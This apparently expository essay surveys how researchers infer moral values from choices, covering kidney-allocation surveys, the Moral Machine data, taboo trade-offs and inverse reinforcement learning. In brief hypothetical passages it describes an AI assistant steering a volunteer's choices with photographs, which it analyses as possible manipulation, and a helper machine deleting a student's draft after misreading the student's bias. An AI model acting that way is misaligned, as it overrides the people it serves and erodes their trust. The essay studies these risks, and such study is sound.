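| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.89 | 0.88 | not run |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In the studies of real people, the top four models' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other, while accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of five or six points. Three of these models are similar because they all rely on a weighted sum of features. A support vector machine separates the two kinds of answer with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The drift-diffusion model also uses response times and treats a decision as evidence that builds up to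 a limit, but in this version a weighted sum sets how fast it builds up. The tie is therefore between adding up raw features and adding up edited ones.

The design of the surveys makes that tie likely. With only three levels (zero, one or two dependents), "any dependents at all" and "the more dependents, the better" both rank one and two above zero. They differ only on whether two ranks above one, and even then the other features often decide the choice.

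### Participant P4

Cousins and colleagues examine one participant in Study One, P4, in detail. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices, logistic regression 76% and a decision tree 70%. A typical participant had about 115 held-out choices, so the gap between the top two models is two or three choices. That gap is also smaller than the standard deviation of each model's accuracy over repeated splits, which was four or five percentage points.

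Dependents and drinking are P4's main concerns in all three models. Past crimes hardly matter in the two-stage model and the logistic regression. In the two-stage model, P4 also cares much more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two, and considers decades of life gained only for patients without dependents. This model also has thresholds for drinking and decades gained in some contexts. The logistic regression shows none of these patterns because its formula cannot represent them. The decision tree also shows that having any dependents is especially important, and that there is a link between dependents and decades gained. Because the tree works quite differently from the two-stage model, their agreement is some evidence for those two claims, though both models learned from the same answers.

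The two models make different predictions when two patients each have one dependent and drink the same amount, but a transplant would give one of them three decades and the other only one. Under the two-stage model, P4 has no reason to prefer either patient. Logistic regression predicts that P4 will choose the patient who would gain more, as long as its weight on decades is positive. In a random survey of this design, about 5% of pairs match on drinking and on a nonzero number of dependents but differ in decades gained. P4 probably answered about 19 such pairs, too few to affect overall accuracy much. Examining those answers separately would still test the claim better than comparing 78% with 76%.

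### Recovering a rule that is already known

Nobody knows P4's true rule, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated five deciders whose rules they wrote themselves, based on heuristics that people had described in interviews. Each simulated decider made 1,000 choices.

- DM1 gives a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise.
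- DM2 prefers a patient with dependents. If both have some, it goes by years gained, then by waiting time.
- DM3 adds up the rounded logarithm of years gained, the number of dependents and a point for waiting five years or more.
- DM4 goes by the rounded logarithm of years gained, then dependents, then waiting time.
- DM5 tallies the features that favor each patient.

For DM1, the fitted editing functions jumped at the correct points, which were the first dependent and after six years of waiting. The two-stage model also predicted better than logistic regression and a neural network for every decider except DM5. That exception is unsurprising, because a score for each patient can't represent DM5's tallying exactly, and equal weights come close to it.

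A small difference in accuracy is weak evidence of which decision rule a real person uses. DM1 definitely uses thresholds, yet logistic regression, which has the wrong form, scored 0.74, while the two-stage model scored 0.76. The gap for P4 was also two percentage points. That gap would be expected if P4 used thresholds, but also if P4 used a weighted sum and the more flexible model scored slightly higher by chance.

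On average, the two-stage model beat logistic regression by four points among the simulated deciders and by no more than one point among real participants. Real people may use these heuristics less strictly than the simulated deciders do. The heuristics may also have been undetectable in the surveys, because no real participant saw a patient who had waited more than four years, so their answers could not reveal a threshold at five or six years.

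Recovering a simulated rule shows that the method can find a threshold when there is one, given 1,000 choices and a rule close to those the model was built to represent. It doesn't show that the method has recovered a human's rule. To interpret P4's result, we also need to know how often the method finds a threshold when there isn't one. For example, if a second dependent adds slightly less weight than the first for someone, their editing curve could easily look like a jump when it has only three points. Testing this would require simulating deciders who use smooth weights, or rules outside the model class, with the same number of levels and choices as real participants had. Even then, a person might use a rule that nobody thought to simulate.

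Cousins and colleagues also caution that a fitted model may represent an idealized version of a person's reasoning, because their axioms describe how someone would ideally decide and real people sometimes break them. They call for user studies of whether people understand and trust the models. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that reason as their users do, reports that many survey respondents consider this shared reasoning essential when an AI's rationale matters to them.

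### Fifteen million decisions about a driverless car

More data can show that a rule is wrong. The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare when it must kill somebody. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used the roughly 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

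They began with three choice models. The utilitarian model gives a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog, and adds up the values on each side. The deontological model represents rules about conduct and takes no account of who would die. It penalizes a side if saving it means swerving, and if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The hybrid model adds the two together:

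value of a side = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of kind i, uᵢ is their value, fₘ is 1 if rule m applies to the side, and λₘ is the strength of that rule. The probability of saving a side is a logistic function of the difference in value between the two sides. The deontological model correctly predicted 63.0% of the decisions held out from fitting, the utilitarian model 71.9% and the hybrid 75.6%. With this many decisions, those gaps are far too large to be chance, so neither pure theory accounts well for the pooled answers.

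A neural network with over 3,000 parameters reached 76.8%. Its inner workings are no help in finding reasons, but its success meant that the hybrid was making errors that some model could avoid. Agrawal and colleagues use the network to find those errors, a method they call scientific regret minimization. If y is the observed answer, f the true pattern, g the simple model and σ² the variance of the noise, then

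average (y − g)² = average (f − g)² + σ².

The largest gaps between model and data are therefore often just noise. In the largest gap the researchers found, 99.4% of 649 people appeared to have chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, which suggests something was wrong with the record. A researcher who tried to explain it would have invented a moral principle to fit an error. A network trained on enough data approximates f better than the raw answers do, so the researchers compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead.

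The largest of these gaps involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. Most participants saved the person, but the hybrid model often predicted the opposite because the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between person and animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that humans come before animals, along with others about age, sex, fitness, status and numbers, and repeated the process. After four rounds, the choice model matched the network's 76.8%.

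The researchers ran three preregistered experiments with new participants to check that they had not merely fitted quirks of one data set. The first tested a prediction that people partly exclude criminals from the priority given to humans. When the human was in the car's path and crossing legally, 65% of participants saved a criminal over a dog, while 88% saved a homeless man over a dog. All 18 comparisons of this kind were significant. In an experiment on unclear crossing signals, all eight results matched the predictions. An experiment on children who cross illegally found three of the four expected differences, but the percentages in the preprint's tables run in the opposite direction from those in the original data.

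Successful predictions like the one about criminals are good evidence that the model captures real regularities in behavior, but weaker evidence about the values behind them. In the final model, a man has a value of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a dog's life is worth almost as much as a man's, and people save the man because of a rule that puts humans first. Agrawal and colleagues also fitted a model by a standard statistical method that starts with every combination of two or three features and drops those that don't help. That model was right 75.8% of the time, one percentage point less than the final model, and gave a man a value of 0.692 and a dog 0.152. In that model, people save the man because his life is worth more than four times as much as the dog's.

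The human-first rule covers only dilemmas with humans on one side and animals on the other, so the models disagree about mixed groups. If nothing else differs, the final model is almost indifferent between saving two men and saving a man with a dog, while the other model gives saving the two men a probability of about 63%. A one-point gap in accuracy over millions of choices is a real difference, and the final model is better supported overall. But its gains came from many added principles, so they don't show that its particular values for a man and a dog are right.

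Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model's overall form and that finding the right form would need a separate method. Because the answers are pooled across people, the model's mix of consequences and rules need not describe any individual.

Newer work uses language models to write the explanations. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu et al. (2026) use outcome-based rewards to train a language model to reason explicitly about people's risky choices. They report high-quality explanations and strong predictions. The same problem arises here, because two explanations that lead to the same prediction would earn the same reward.

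### Trades that people would rather not make

A weighted sum always implies an exchange rate, for example between lives and euros. Psychologists call a trade taboo when it gives up something sacred, such as human life, for something secular, such as money. The reverse trade, spending money to save lives, is not taboo. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* and concluded that standard choice models leave out such moral considerations.

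In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) modelled taboo trade-offs with the penalty τ from the table of rules. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters whether they supported or opposed each of 16 versions of a road-building plan. Each version raised or lowered the annual car tax by 300 euros, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The penalty applied to any plan that cut taxes or travel time while increasing injuries or deaths.

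Adding the penalty hardly improved the fit. The log-likelihood (the total log loss with its sign reversed) rose from −721.2 to −719.5, or by about 0.001 per choice, and a common measure of fit that allows for the extra parameter was 0.339 for both models. The penalty was −0.44, with a standard error of 0.23, which is borderline significant. But the weights on deaths and injuries fell by about a tenth and those on tax and time rose by slightly less, so the tax increase that people would accept to prevent one death fell by nearly a fifth. The general preference for leaving things as they are also dropped, from 0.93 to 0.63, so some of what looked like conservatism in the additive model looks like moral discomfort in the model with the penalty.

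The evidence for a penalty on taboo trades is stronger when the model lets the penalty vary between people. In one comparison, this improved the log-likelihood by 22 points, with two extra parameters. But the estimated spread was so wide that it implied about a third of people were attracted to taboo trades. Chorus and colleagues mention this possibility of "taboo-loving," but the wide spread may also mean that the penalty partly reflects some other difference between people.

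Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, found a much larger effect on the conclusions. They asked 708 Dutch people to choose between health insurance policies that differed only in monthly premiums and in deaths from inadequate coverage. Adding penalties to an additive model raised the log-likelihood from −6,647 to −6,575. With 9,912 choices, this gain is highly significant, but it is only 0.007 per choice, so both models would belong to a Rashomon set with a margin of 0.01. In the additive model, people would pay 1.98 euros a month to save 1,000 lives. In the penalty model, they would pay 0.57 euros, plus a flat 20.26 euros to avoid choosing a policy that cuts premiums at the cost of additional deaths.

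Suppose the cheaper policy is of that taboo kind and the alternative would save 1,000 more lives. The additive model implies that people would accept a premium about 2 euros higher for the alternative, and the penalty model implies about 21 euros. For 20,000 more lives, the additive model implies about 40 euros and the penalty model about 32. A government using the additive model would therefore reject many drugs for rare diseases that it would approve under the penalty model, but would be more willing to pay for very large gains.

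Other rules could produce the same penalty. Each choice in the insurance study set a cheaper policy against one with fewer deaths, so a flat penalty on the cheaper policy is equivalent to a flat bonus for saving lives, however many are saved. A group in which some people always choose fewer deaths and others weigh costs against lives would produce much the same pattern of choices. With only two features, an unlimited penalty is identical to a lexicographic rule that puts lives first. Smeele and colleagues leave the comparison with lexicographic and cut-off rules to future research, and they didn't test whether the penalty model predicts new choices better.

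Their second experiment, on organ transplants, gives the penalty little support. Among 691 people, adding the penalty improved the log-likelihood by 0.06, and the additive model scored better on a standard criterion that counts extra parameters against a model. The estimated penalty was slightly positive, though the text describes it as negative. When the researchers divided respondents into four groups, only one, about 16% of the sample, showed a penalty in the expected direction, and it was significant only at the 10% level. Deaths significantly affected that group's choices, but cost and quality of life did not, a pattern that would also appear if people simply considered lives. In the insurance data, the researchers also set the penalty to zero wherever a group's estimate was significantly positive, because a liking for taboo trades contradicts the theory. This makes the theory look more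 consistent with the data than it was.

### Choosing the simplest rule

When several rules fit about equally well, many researchers would choose the simplest. They have a good statistical reason to do so, because a rule with few adjustable parts is less able to fit chance patterns in the data. Tallying, for example, has no weights to adjust once we know which direction is better on each feature. If it predicted someone's choices as well as a model with 20 fitted numbers, its success would be more impressive.

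Two standard criteria put a price on complexity. With k fitted parameters, n choices and a maximized likelihood L, they are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

and lower is better. In Study One of Cousins and colleagues, logistic regression needs four weights. The two-stage model needs eight numbers without a context and 20 if one feature can change how the person edits the other three. With 383 choices, BIC would prefer the eight-number version only if it reduced the log loss by at least 0.03 per choice, and the 20-number version only if it reduced it by 0.12. (The second figure is somewhat unfair, because the fitting method discourages large differences between contexts.) P4's supposed indifference to decades gained among patients with dependents depends on the 20-number version, so by this standard it would need a lot of support.

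People also have limited time and attention, and heuristics such as thresholds and tallying save effort. Someone answering 60 questions a day about kidneys is unlikely to be multiplying and adding in their head. This supports rules that are easy to carry out, which aren't always the ones with the fewest parameters. A threshold is easier to apply than a sliding scale, but it takes an extra number to describe in the two-stage model. "Never trade lives for money" is a simpler instruction than any exchange rate, even though the penalty model has one more parameter than the additive model. A rule's simplicity therefore depends on the language the researcher uses to describe it.

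The statistical criteria also depend on how many questions the researcher asked. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the penalty for complexity becomes negligible in a very large data set, and their neural network had a better AIC than the 22-parameter hybrid model. With 15 million choices, an average improvement of about 0.0002 in log loss would have been enough to offset the penalty for all the network's extra parameters. It is more sensible to treat these criteria as a guide to how much detail the data can support, because always taking the best-scoring model to be a person's own rule would imply that people's morals become more complicated the more questions they answer.

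People's moral judgments may simply be complicated. Modeling the Moral Machine choices required exceptions involving criminals and interactions between age and illegal crossing, and the two simplest models were at least five percentage points less accurate than the network. An account that leaves out someone's exceptions will be wrong in the cases where they apply.

Choosing the simpler rule is a reasonable default for predicting more choices of the same kind, but a poor way to predict what someone would do in an unfamiliar case. The lexicographic rule in the earlier example needs only an order of importance, while the weighted sum needs three numbers, so a researcher who breaks ties by simplicity would pick the lexicographic rule. They would then infer that the respondent would give the kidney to the parent even if the child would gain five decades, although none of the survey's 351 possible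 questions provides evidence about that choice.

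## Values, beliefs and mistakes behind the same behavior

The models so far explain each choice by what the person cares about, plus random noise. But people also overlook facts, misjudge odds and act on false beliefs. A model's weight on youth could reflect a value, a wrong guess about life expectancy, or a habit of reading only the first line of a patient's file.

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Researchers usually express the goals as a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions by how much the agent values them. Many reward functions fit a person's behavior, even if the person never makes mistakes and the researcher knows what they would do in every situation.

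### A chooser who makes no mistakes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave behavior the same. It covers decisions made in steps. At each step, a person in state s takes an action a, ends up in state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The person maximizes the total reward, but each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1.

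Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing, because the best plan stays the best. Adding a constant to the reward for every step is also harmless if all plans last equally long. (If some end early, a positive constant favors the ones that drag on.)

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

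In effect, the person receives an advance on entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole plan the advances and repayments cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every plan that begins there. (A state that ends the process must have a potential of zero.)

Suppose a surgeon's patient is waiting, ready for a transplant, or finished. The surgeon can give a waiting patient a drug that makes them ready, refer them to another hospital, or delay. The surgeon can operate on a ready patient or delay. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, the ready state has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

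| Patient's state | Surgeon's action | Next state | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Delay | Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting | Refer | Finished | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | Give the drug | Ready | 0 | 9 |
| Ready | Delay | Ready | 0 | −1 |
| Ready | Operate | Finished | 10 | 0 |

R₁ describes a surgeon who values transplants and, to a lesser degree, referrals, while R₂ seems to describe one who enjoys giving the drug and gets nothing from operating. Yet the two surgeons behave identically. Giving the drug and then operating is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R₁ and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R₂, so both prefer it to a referral. With a ready patient, operating at once is worth 1 point more than operating one step later under either function.

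An error-free surgeon's choices reveal even less. Since this surgeon never refers anyone, the reward for a referral could be any number below 9. A slightly erratic surgeon, who picks better options more often than worse ones, would reveal more, because the share of patients referred would show how close a referral comes to being the best option. Systematic errors can help too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whatever they want, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows that the person is over-optimistic can then tell which reward is larger.

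### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is a problem only for some applications. They describe this as a difference in the applications' tolerance of ambiguity. If the hospital wants to predict what the surgeon will do with the next patient, and nothing else has changed, R₁ and R₂ are equally good.

If a bad batch of the drug leaves patients waiting, the drug is pointless under R₁, so the surgeon refers the patient. Under R₂, if the 9 points are for giving the drug, the surgeon keeps giving it forever, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 points. But if the 9 points are for the patient becoming ready, a failed dose earns nothing, and the two surgeons agree again.

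Many studies define rewards by state and action alone, which amounts to awarding the points for giving the drug. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, shows that shaped rewards of this kind can predict the same behavior in one environment and different behavior in another. Making the reward depend on the next state as well doesn't solve the problem, because no dose had failed before, so the old behavior contains no information about the reward for a failed dose. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's consequences have changed, behavior from the old environment can leave the expected reward for that action completely undetermined.

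More data from the old environment, however detailed, would not help, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows, but data from a new environment might. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and co-workers that behavior in two environments identifies the rewards up to a constant if the consequences differ enough between them. A researcher who had watched the surgeon work with both good and bad batches could therefore rule out that the surgeon loves giving the drug. But the proof assumes that the surgeon pursues the rewards competently.

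### Any values fit some set of mistakes

The problem gets much worse without that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all the person's errors and biases. If π is the person's behavior in every possible situation, a pair (p, R) fits when p(R) = π.

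Every reward function R belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann use three extreme pairs to show what this allows. The same pairs can be applied to a nurse who always gives pain relief to the patient in the most pain.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of the nurse |
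|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Values nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the nurse does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the nurse does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything he does and always picks what he hates most |

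Economists have a version of the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust note that a researcher can always fit a person's choices perfectly, without explaining them, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it.

Observing the person in new environments doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including ones that never arise, and all three pairs still fit. They see this as an example of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. (Philosophers can similarly rewrite rival moral theories so that they imply identical verdicts.) In practice, a machine built to serve the nurse's values could end up serving the opposite values.

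### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these contrived-looking pairs by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally would. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is a standard way to formalize Occam's razor.

The simplest pair that fits produces π when its planner runs on its reward function, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for π. A program for π, in turn, needs only a short addition to become one of the extreme pairs, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "score 1 for doing this." The extreme pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Reversing someone's values also adds very little to the program. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), which uses two extra minus signs to flip both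 the reward function and the planner's response to it.

Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing complex planners favors the greedy planner, and penalizing complex reward functions favors one that assigns zero to everything. Penalizing slow programs doesn't remove the extreme pairs either.

Some of this argument is only semi-formal. Simplicity again depends on the language of description, and one could invent a programming language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the extreme ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security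 numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

That evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the extreme pairs are only as simple as the sensible one, simplicity still gives no reason to prefer one over another, and the reversal of signs doesn't rely on any conjecture.

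Nobody would seriously believe that the nurse hates relieving pain. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and infer that people must rely on shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no one can derive them from observation alone. The theorem doesn't show how strong the assumptions have to be. Quite weak ones may be enough to dismiss the anti-greedy nurse, but choosing between two ordinary explanations is much harder.

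### Passing over a stranger

A volunteer has one place left in a hospital van, and an acquaintance and a stranger both want it. Each person's file rates their need from 0 to 10. Over many such decisions, the volunteer takes the stranger only if the stranger's need is more than twice the acquaintance's.

One reading is partiality, which means that the volunteer cares half as much about a stranger's need. Another is inattention. The volunteer cares equally about both but skims the strangers' files and registers only half of what is in them. Let v be the value that the volunteer puts on a stranger's need, relative to an acquaintance's, and m the share of it that the volunteer notices. The stranger gets the place when

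v × m × (stranger's need) > (acquaintance's need).

The choices reveal only the product, v × m = 0.5. Any pair of numbers with that product fits the choices, but what the volunteer should choose by their own values depends on which pair is correct.

| Reading | v | m | Stranger 8, acquaintance 5 | Stranger 8, acquaintance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0.5 | 1 | Acquaintance | Acquaintance |
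| Inattentive | 1 | 0.5 | Stranger | Acquaintance |
| Devoted to strangers, very inattentive | 2 | 0.25 | Stranger | Stranger |

In both cases the volunteer actually picks the acquaintance. A system that only has to predict the volunteer can ignore the difference between the readings, but one meant to help the volunteer should leave the first choice alone under the partial reading and point out the stranger's file under the other two.

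The readings also imply different answers about what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI assistant starts showing the volunteer photographs of strangers in need, and the volunteer begins to choose the strangers. The assistant has corrected a lapse if the volunteer was inattentive, but has pushed them away from their own values if they were partial. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI system as overriding someone's reward function when it steers the person into situations where they act badly according to that function. Whether the assistant has done this depends on which reward function the observer attributed to the volunteer.

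Even a full record of which files the volunteer read might not show whether the behavior reflects the volunteer's values or a mistake. Many people would say that someone who never looks at strangers' files doesn't care much about strangers. On that view, the inattention expresses the volunteer's values, and calling it a mistake already assumes something about what those values are.

### What the person believed

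Opposite values can also lead to the same action, without any mistakes in planning, if the person's beliefs differ too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player named Alice has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is so strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this hand.

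Beliefs add many unknowns. Rawat and Rust count 22 numbers that describe the rewards, beliefs and patience of someone who faces three situations with two options in each, while that person's choices reveal only three probabilities. A few of the 22 are redundant because probabilities must add up to 1, but that still leaves far more than three unknowns. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise treats an agent's beliefs about the world as only partly identifiable from behavior.

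Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. They can then estimate the real probabilities from data and attribute to preferences whatever those probabilities don't explain. In moral cases, this mistakes factual errors for values. Suppose someone cares only about years of life gained and thinks a transplant would give a 30-year-old 20 more years than a 70-year-old, when the true difference is 12. Economists who use the true figure will find that this person favors the young more than a 12-year difference can explain, and will attribute the effect of the other 8 years to a preference for youth.

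Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose explicitly modeling the beliefs of people who rate the work of AI systems and may misunderstand what they are rating. In their model, a person's rating of an item is a weighted sum of the features the person believes it has. The item's real value to that person is calculated with the same weights from the features it actually has.

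In one of their examples, an evaluator gives valid code 3 points and takes off 5 for a security vulnerability. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in a valid program and gives it 3. A researcher who compares this rating with the program's actual contents, and already knows that validity is worth 3, will conclude that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities. A researcher who knows what the evaluator believed will see that the rating can't show whether the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, doesn't mind them or even likes them. Adding a valid program with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem, because its rating of −2 shows that the evaluator takes off 5 for the vulnerability.

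The general rule is that a change in someone's values goes undetected if it makes no difference to any item as the person sees it, and does harm if it makes a difference to some item as it really is. In symbols, let E be the matrix of believed features, Λ the matrix of true features and V the set of values that the researcher considers possible. The remaining ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where ker E contains every change in values that E turns into zero.

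The rule also applies to the kidney respondent who guesses years gained from the listed features. Even with a perfect record of the guesses, researchers can't tell whether the respondent values the years or the features themselves unless the survey includes patients whose gain, in the respondent's view, doesn't follow from those features.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is theoretical so far. It also assumes that people rate items correctly given what they believe, so every mistake is a factual one. This fits the inattentive volunteer fairly well, but not someone who knows all the facts and acts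 on impulse.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most researchers avoid the planner problem by assuming that people are nearly rational, meaning that the better an option is by their own standards, the more often they pick it. The Bradley–Terry formula already contains this assumption. The assumption rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy nurses, but not a reward for whatever the person happens to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a reward can explain any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring.

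The assumption also fixes the explanation of the volunteer's behavior before anyone looks at the evidence. Random noise can't produce a consistent tendency to choose against strangers, so a model that includes no other kind of error must attribute that tendency to the volunteer's values. Such a model therefore makes the normative assumption that whatever people do consistently reflects their values.

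*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a model can infer the wrong values from behavior. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A model that took this behavior at face value would infer that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines. In fact, the student underestimated how long the work would take, a common bias called the planning fallacy. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If a model explains the late nights by a taste for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine meant to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

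Researchers can make their models of human error more realistic, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model will be free of mistakes. They think the important question is whether a small mistake in the model causes a small or a large mistake about the person's values. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred rewards, although the errors shrank as the models improved. This is some reason to keep improving the models. But the experimenters could measure the errors only because they knew the true rewards, which researchers don't know when they study people's moral choices.

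### Learning someone's mistakes where the goal is clear

In some tasks, we do know what a person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and co-workers assumed that servers want to win the game, and used that assumption to infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

Shah and colleagues tried to use known goals to learn biases. They simulated agents, each with a built-in flaw, that moved around a grid toward rewards. Some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, and others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning on grids where they knew the rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on other grids. They also tried a version without known rewards, in which the planner started out close to rational and could become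 less so to fit the data.

In the 2019 experiment, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less precisely than an exact algorithm, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Today's networks would probably plan better, but they would still need some tasks in which the goal is known.

A researcher could create such a task by telling the volunteer, "Pick whoever needs the place more, and ignore everything else." If the volunteer still treats a stranger's 8 as a 4, then m is 0.5, and the ordinary choices imply that v is 1. If the volunteer now treats it as an 8, then m is 1 and v is 0.5, which means the volunteer is partial. This inference assumes the volunteer reads the files the same way with and without the instructions. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a person plans the same way in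 sufficiently similar environments, but admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. An instruction to compare needs is likely to make anyone read more carefully, and the researcher would then mistake an inattentive volunteer for a partial one.

### Detecting a bias by intervening

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect a bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

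Suppose a caseworker chooses between two programs, one of which helps 60% of families and the other 20%, and misremembers half of all failures as successes. The programs then seem to help 80% and 60% of families. Biechy and colleagues prove that this caseworker makes choices with exactly the same probabilities as one who remembers accurately, starts with the same beliefs, and works where the true rates are 80% and 60%. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, three methods of telling biased and unbiased users apart were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. An observer who could also see the results of the choices learned which users were biased.

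It is easier to detect confirmation bias, in which people dismiss failures more readily the surer they are of an option. If the observer repeatedly makes the favored option fail, an unbiased user gives it up but a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, this test separated the two types almost completely in 16 to 27 rounds. But it can be useless for detecting a fixed bias, such as overlooking a constant share of the successes.

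Biechy and colleagues don't recommend doing this to people. They expect 16 failures in a row would frustrate users or drive them away, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. The test is also limited in what it could show about values, because both types of simulated user have the same goal of getting successes. A real caseworker might stay with a failing program out of loyalty to its staff, and the test would classify this value as a bias.

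### Correcting judgments by people's own standards

Another approach is to ask people which influences on their judgments they would reject. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in 1976 that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to make this kind of correction systematic in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). They imagine a surgeon who has to decide at three in the morning which patient gets a kidney. An AI system trained on the surgeon's earlier judgments would predict what the surgeon would say if informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

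They suggest a separate method for each kind of error. For bias, they ask people which features should not affect who gets a kidney. The vast majority of their participants named race, gender, religion and wealth, among others, so the researchers would leave these out of the patient descriptions and watch for stand-ins such as postal codes. For ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information. If a judgment changes when someone learns a fact they consider relevant, the earlier judgment depended on not knowing it. For confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If a feature weighs heavily only when there are nine, the participant may have been overwhelmed.

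Confusion is the hardest of the three to diagnose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that how much one consideration should count can legitimately depend on others. Having five children may be a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if the parent was convicted of child abuse. A weight that changes as more features are added could reflect confusion or a sensible exception, and they concede that it may not be easy to tell which. They had not tested all of these methods when they wrote.

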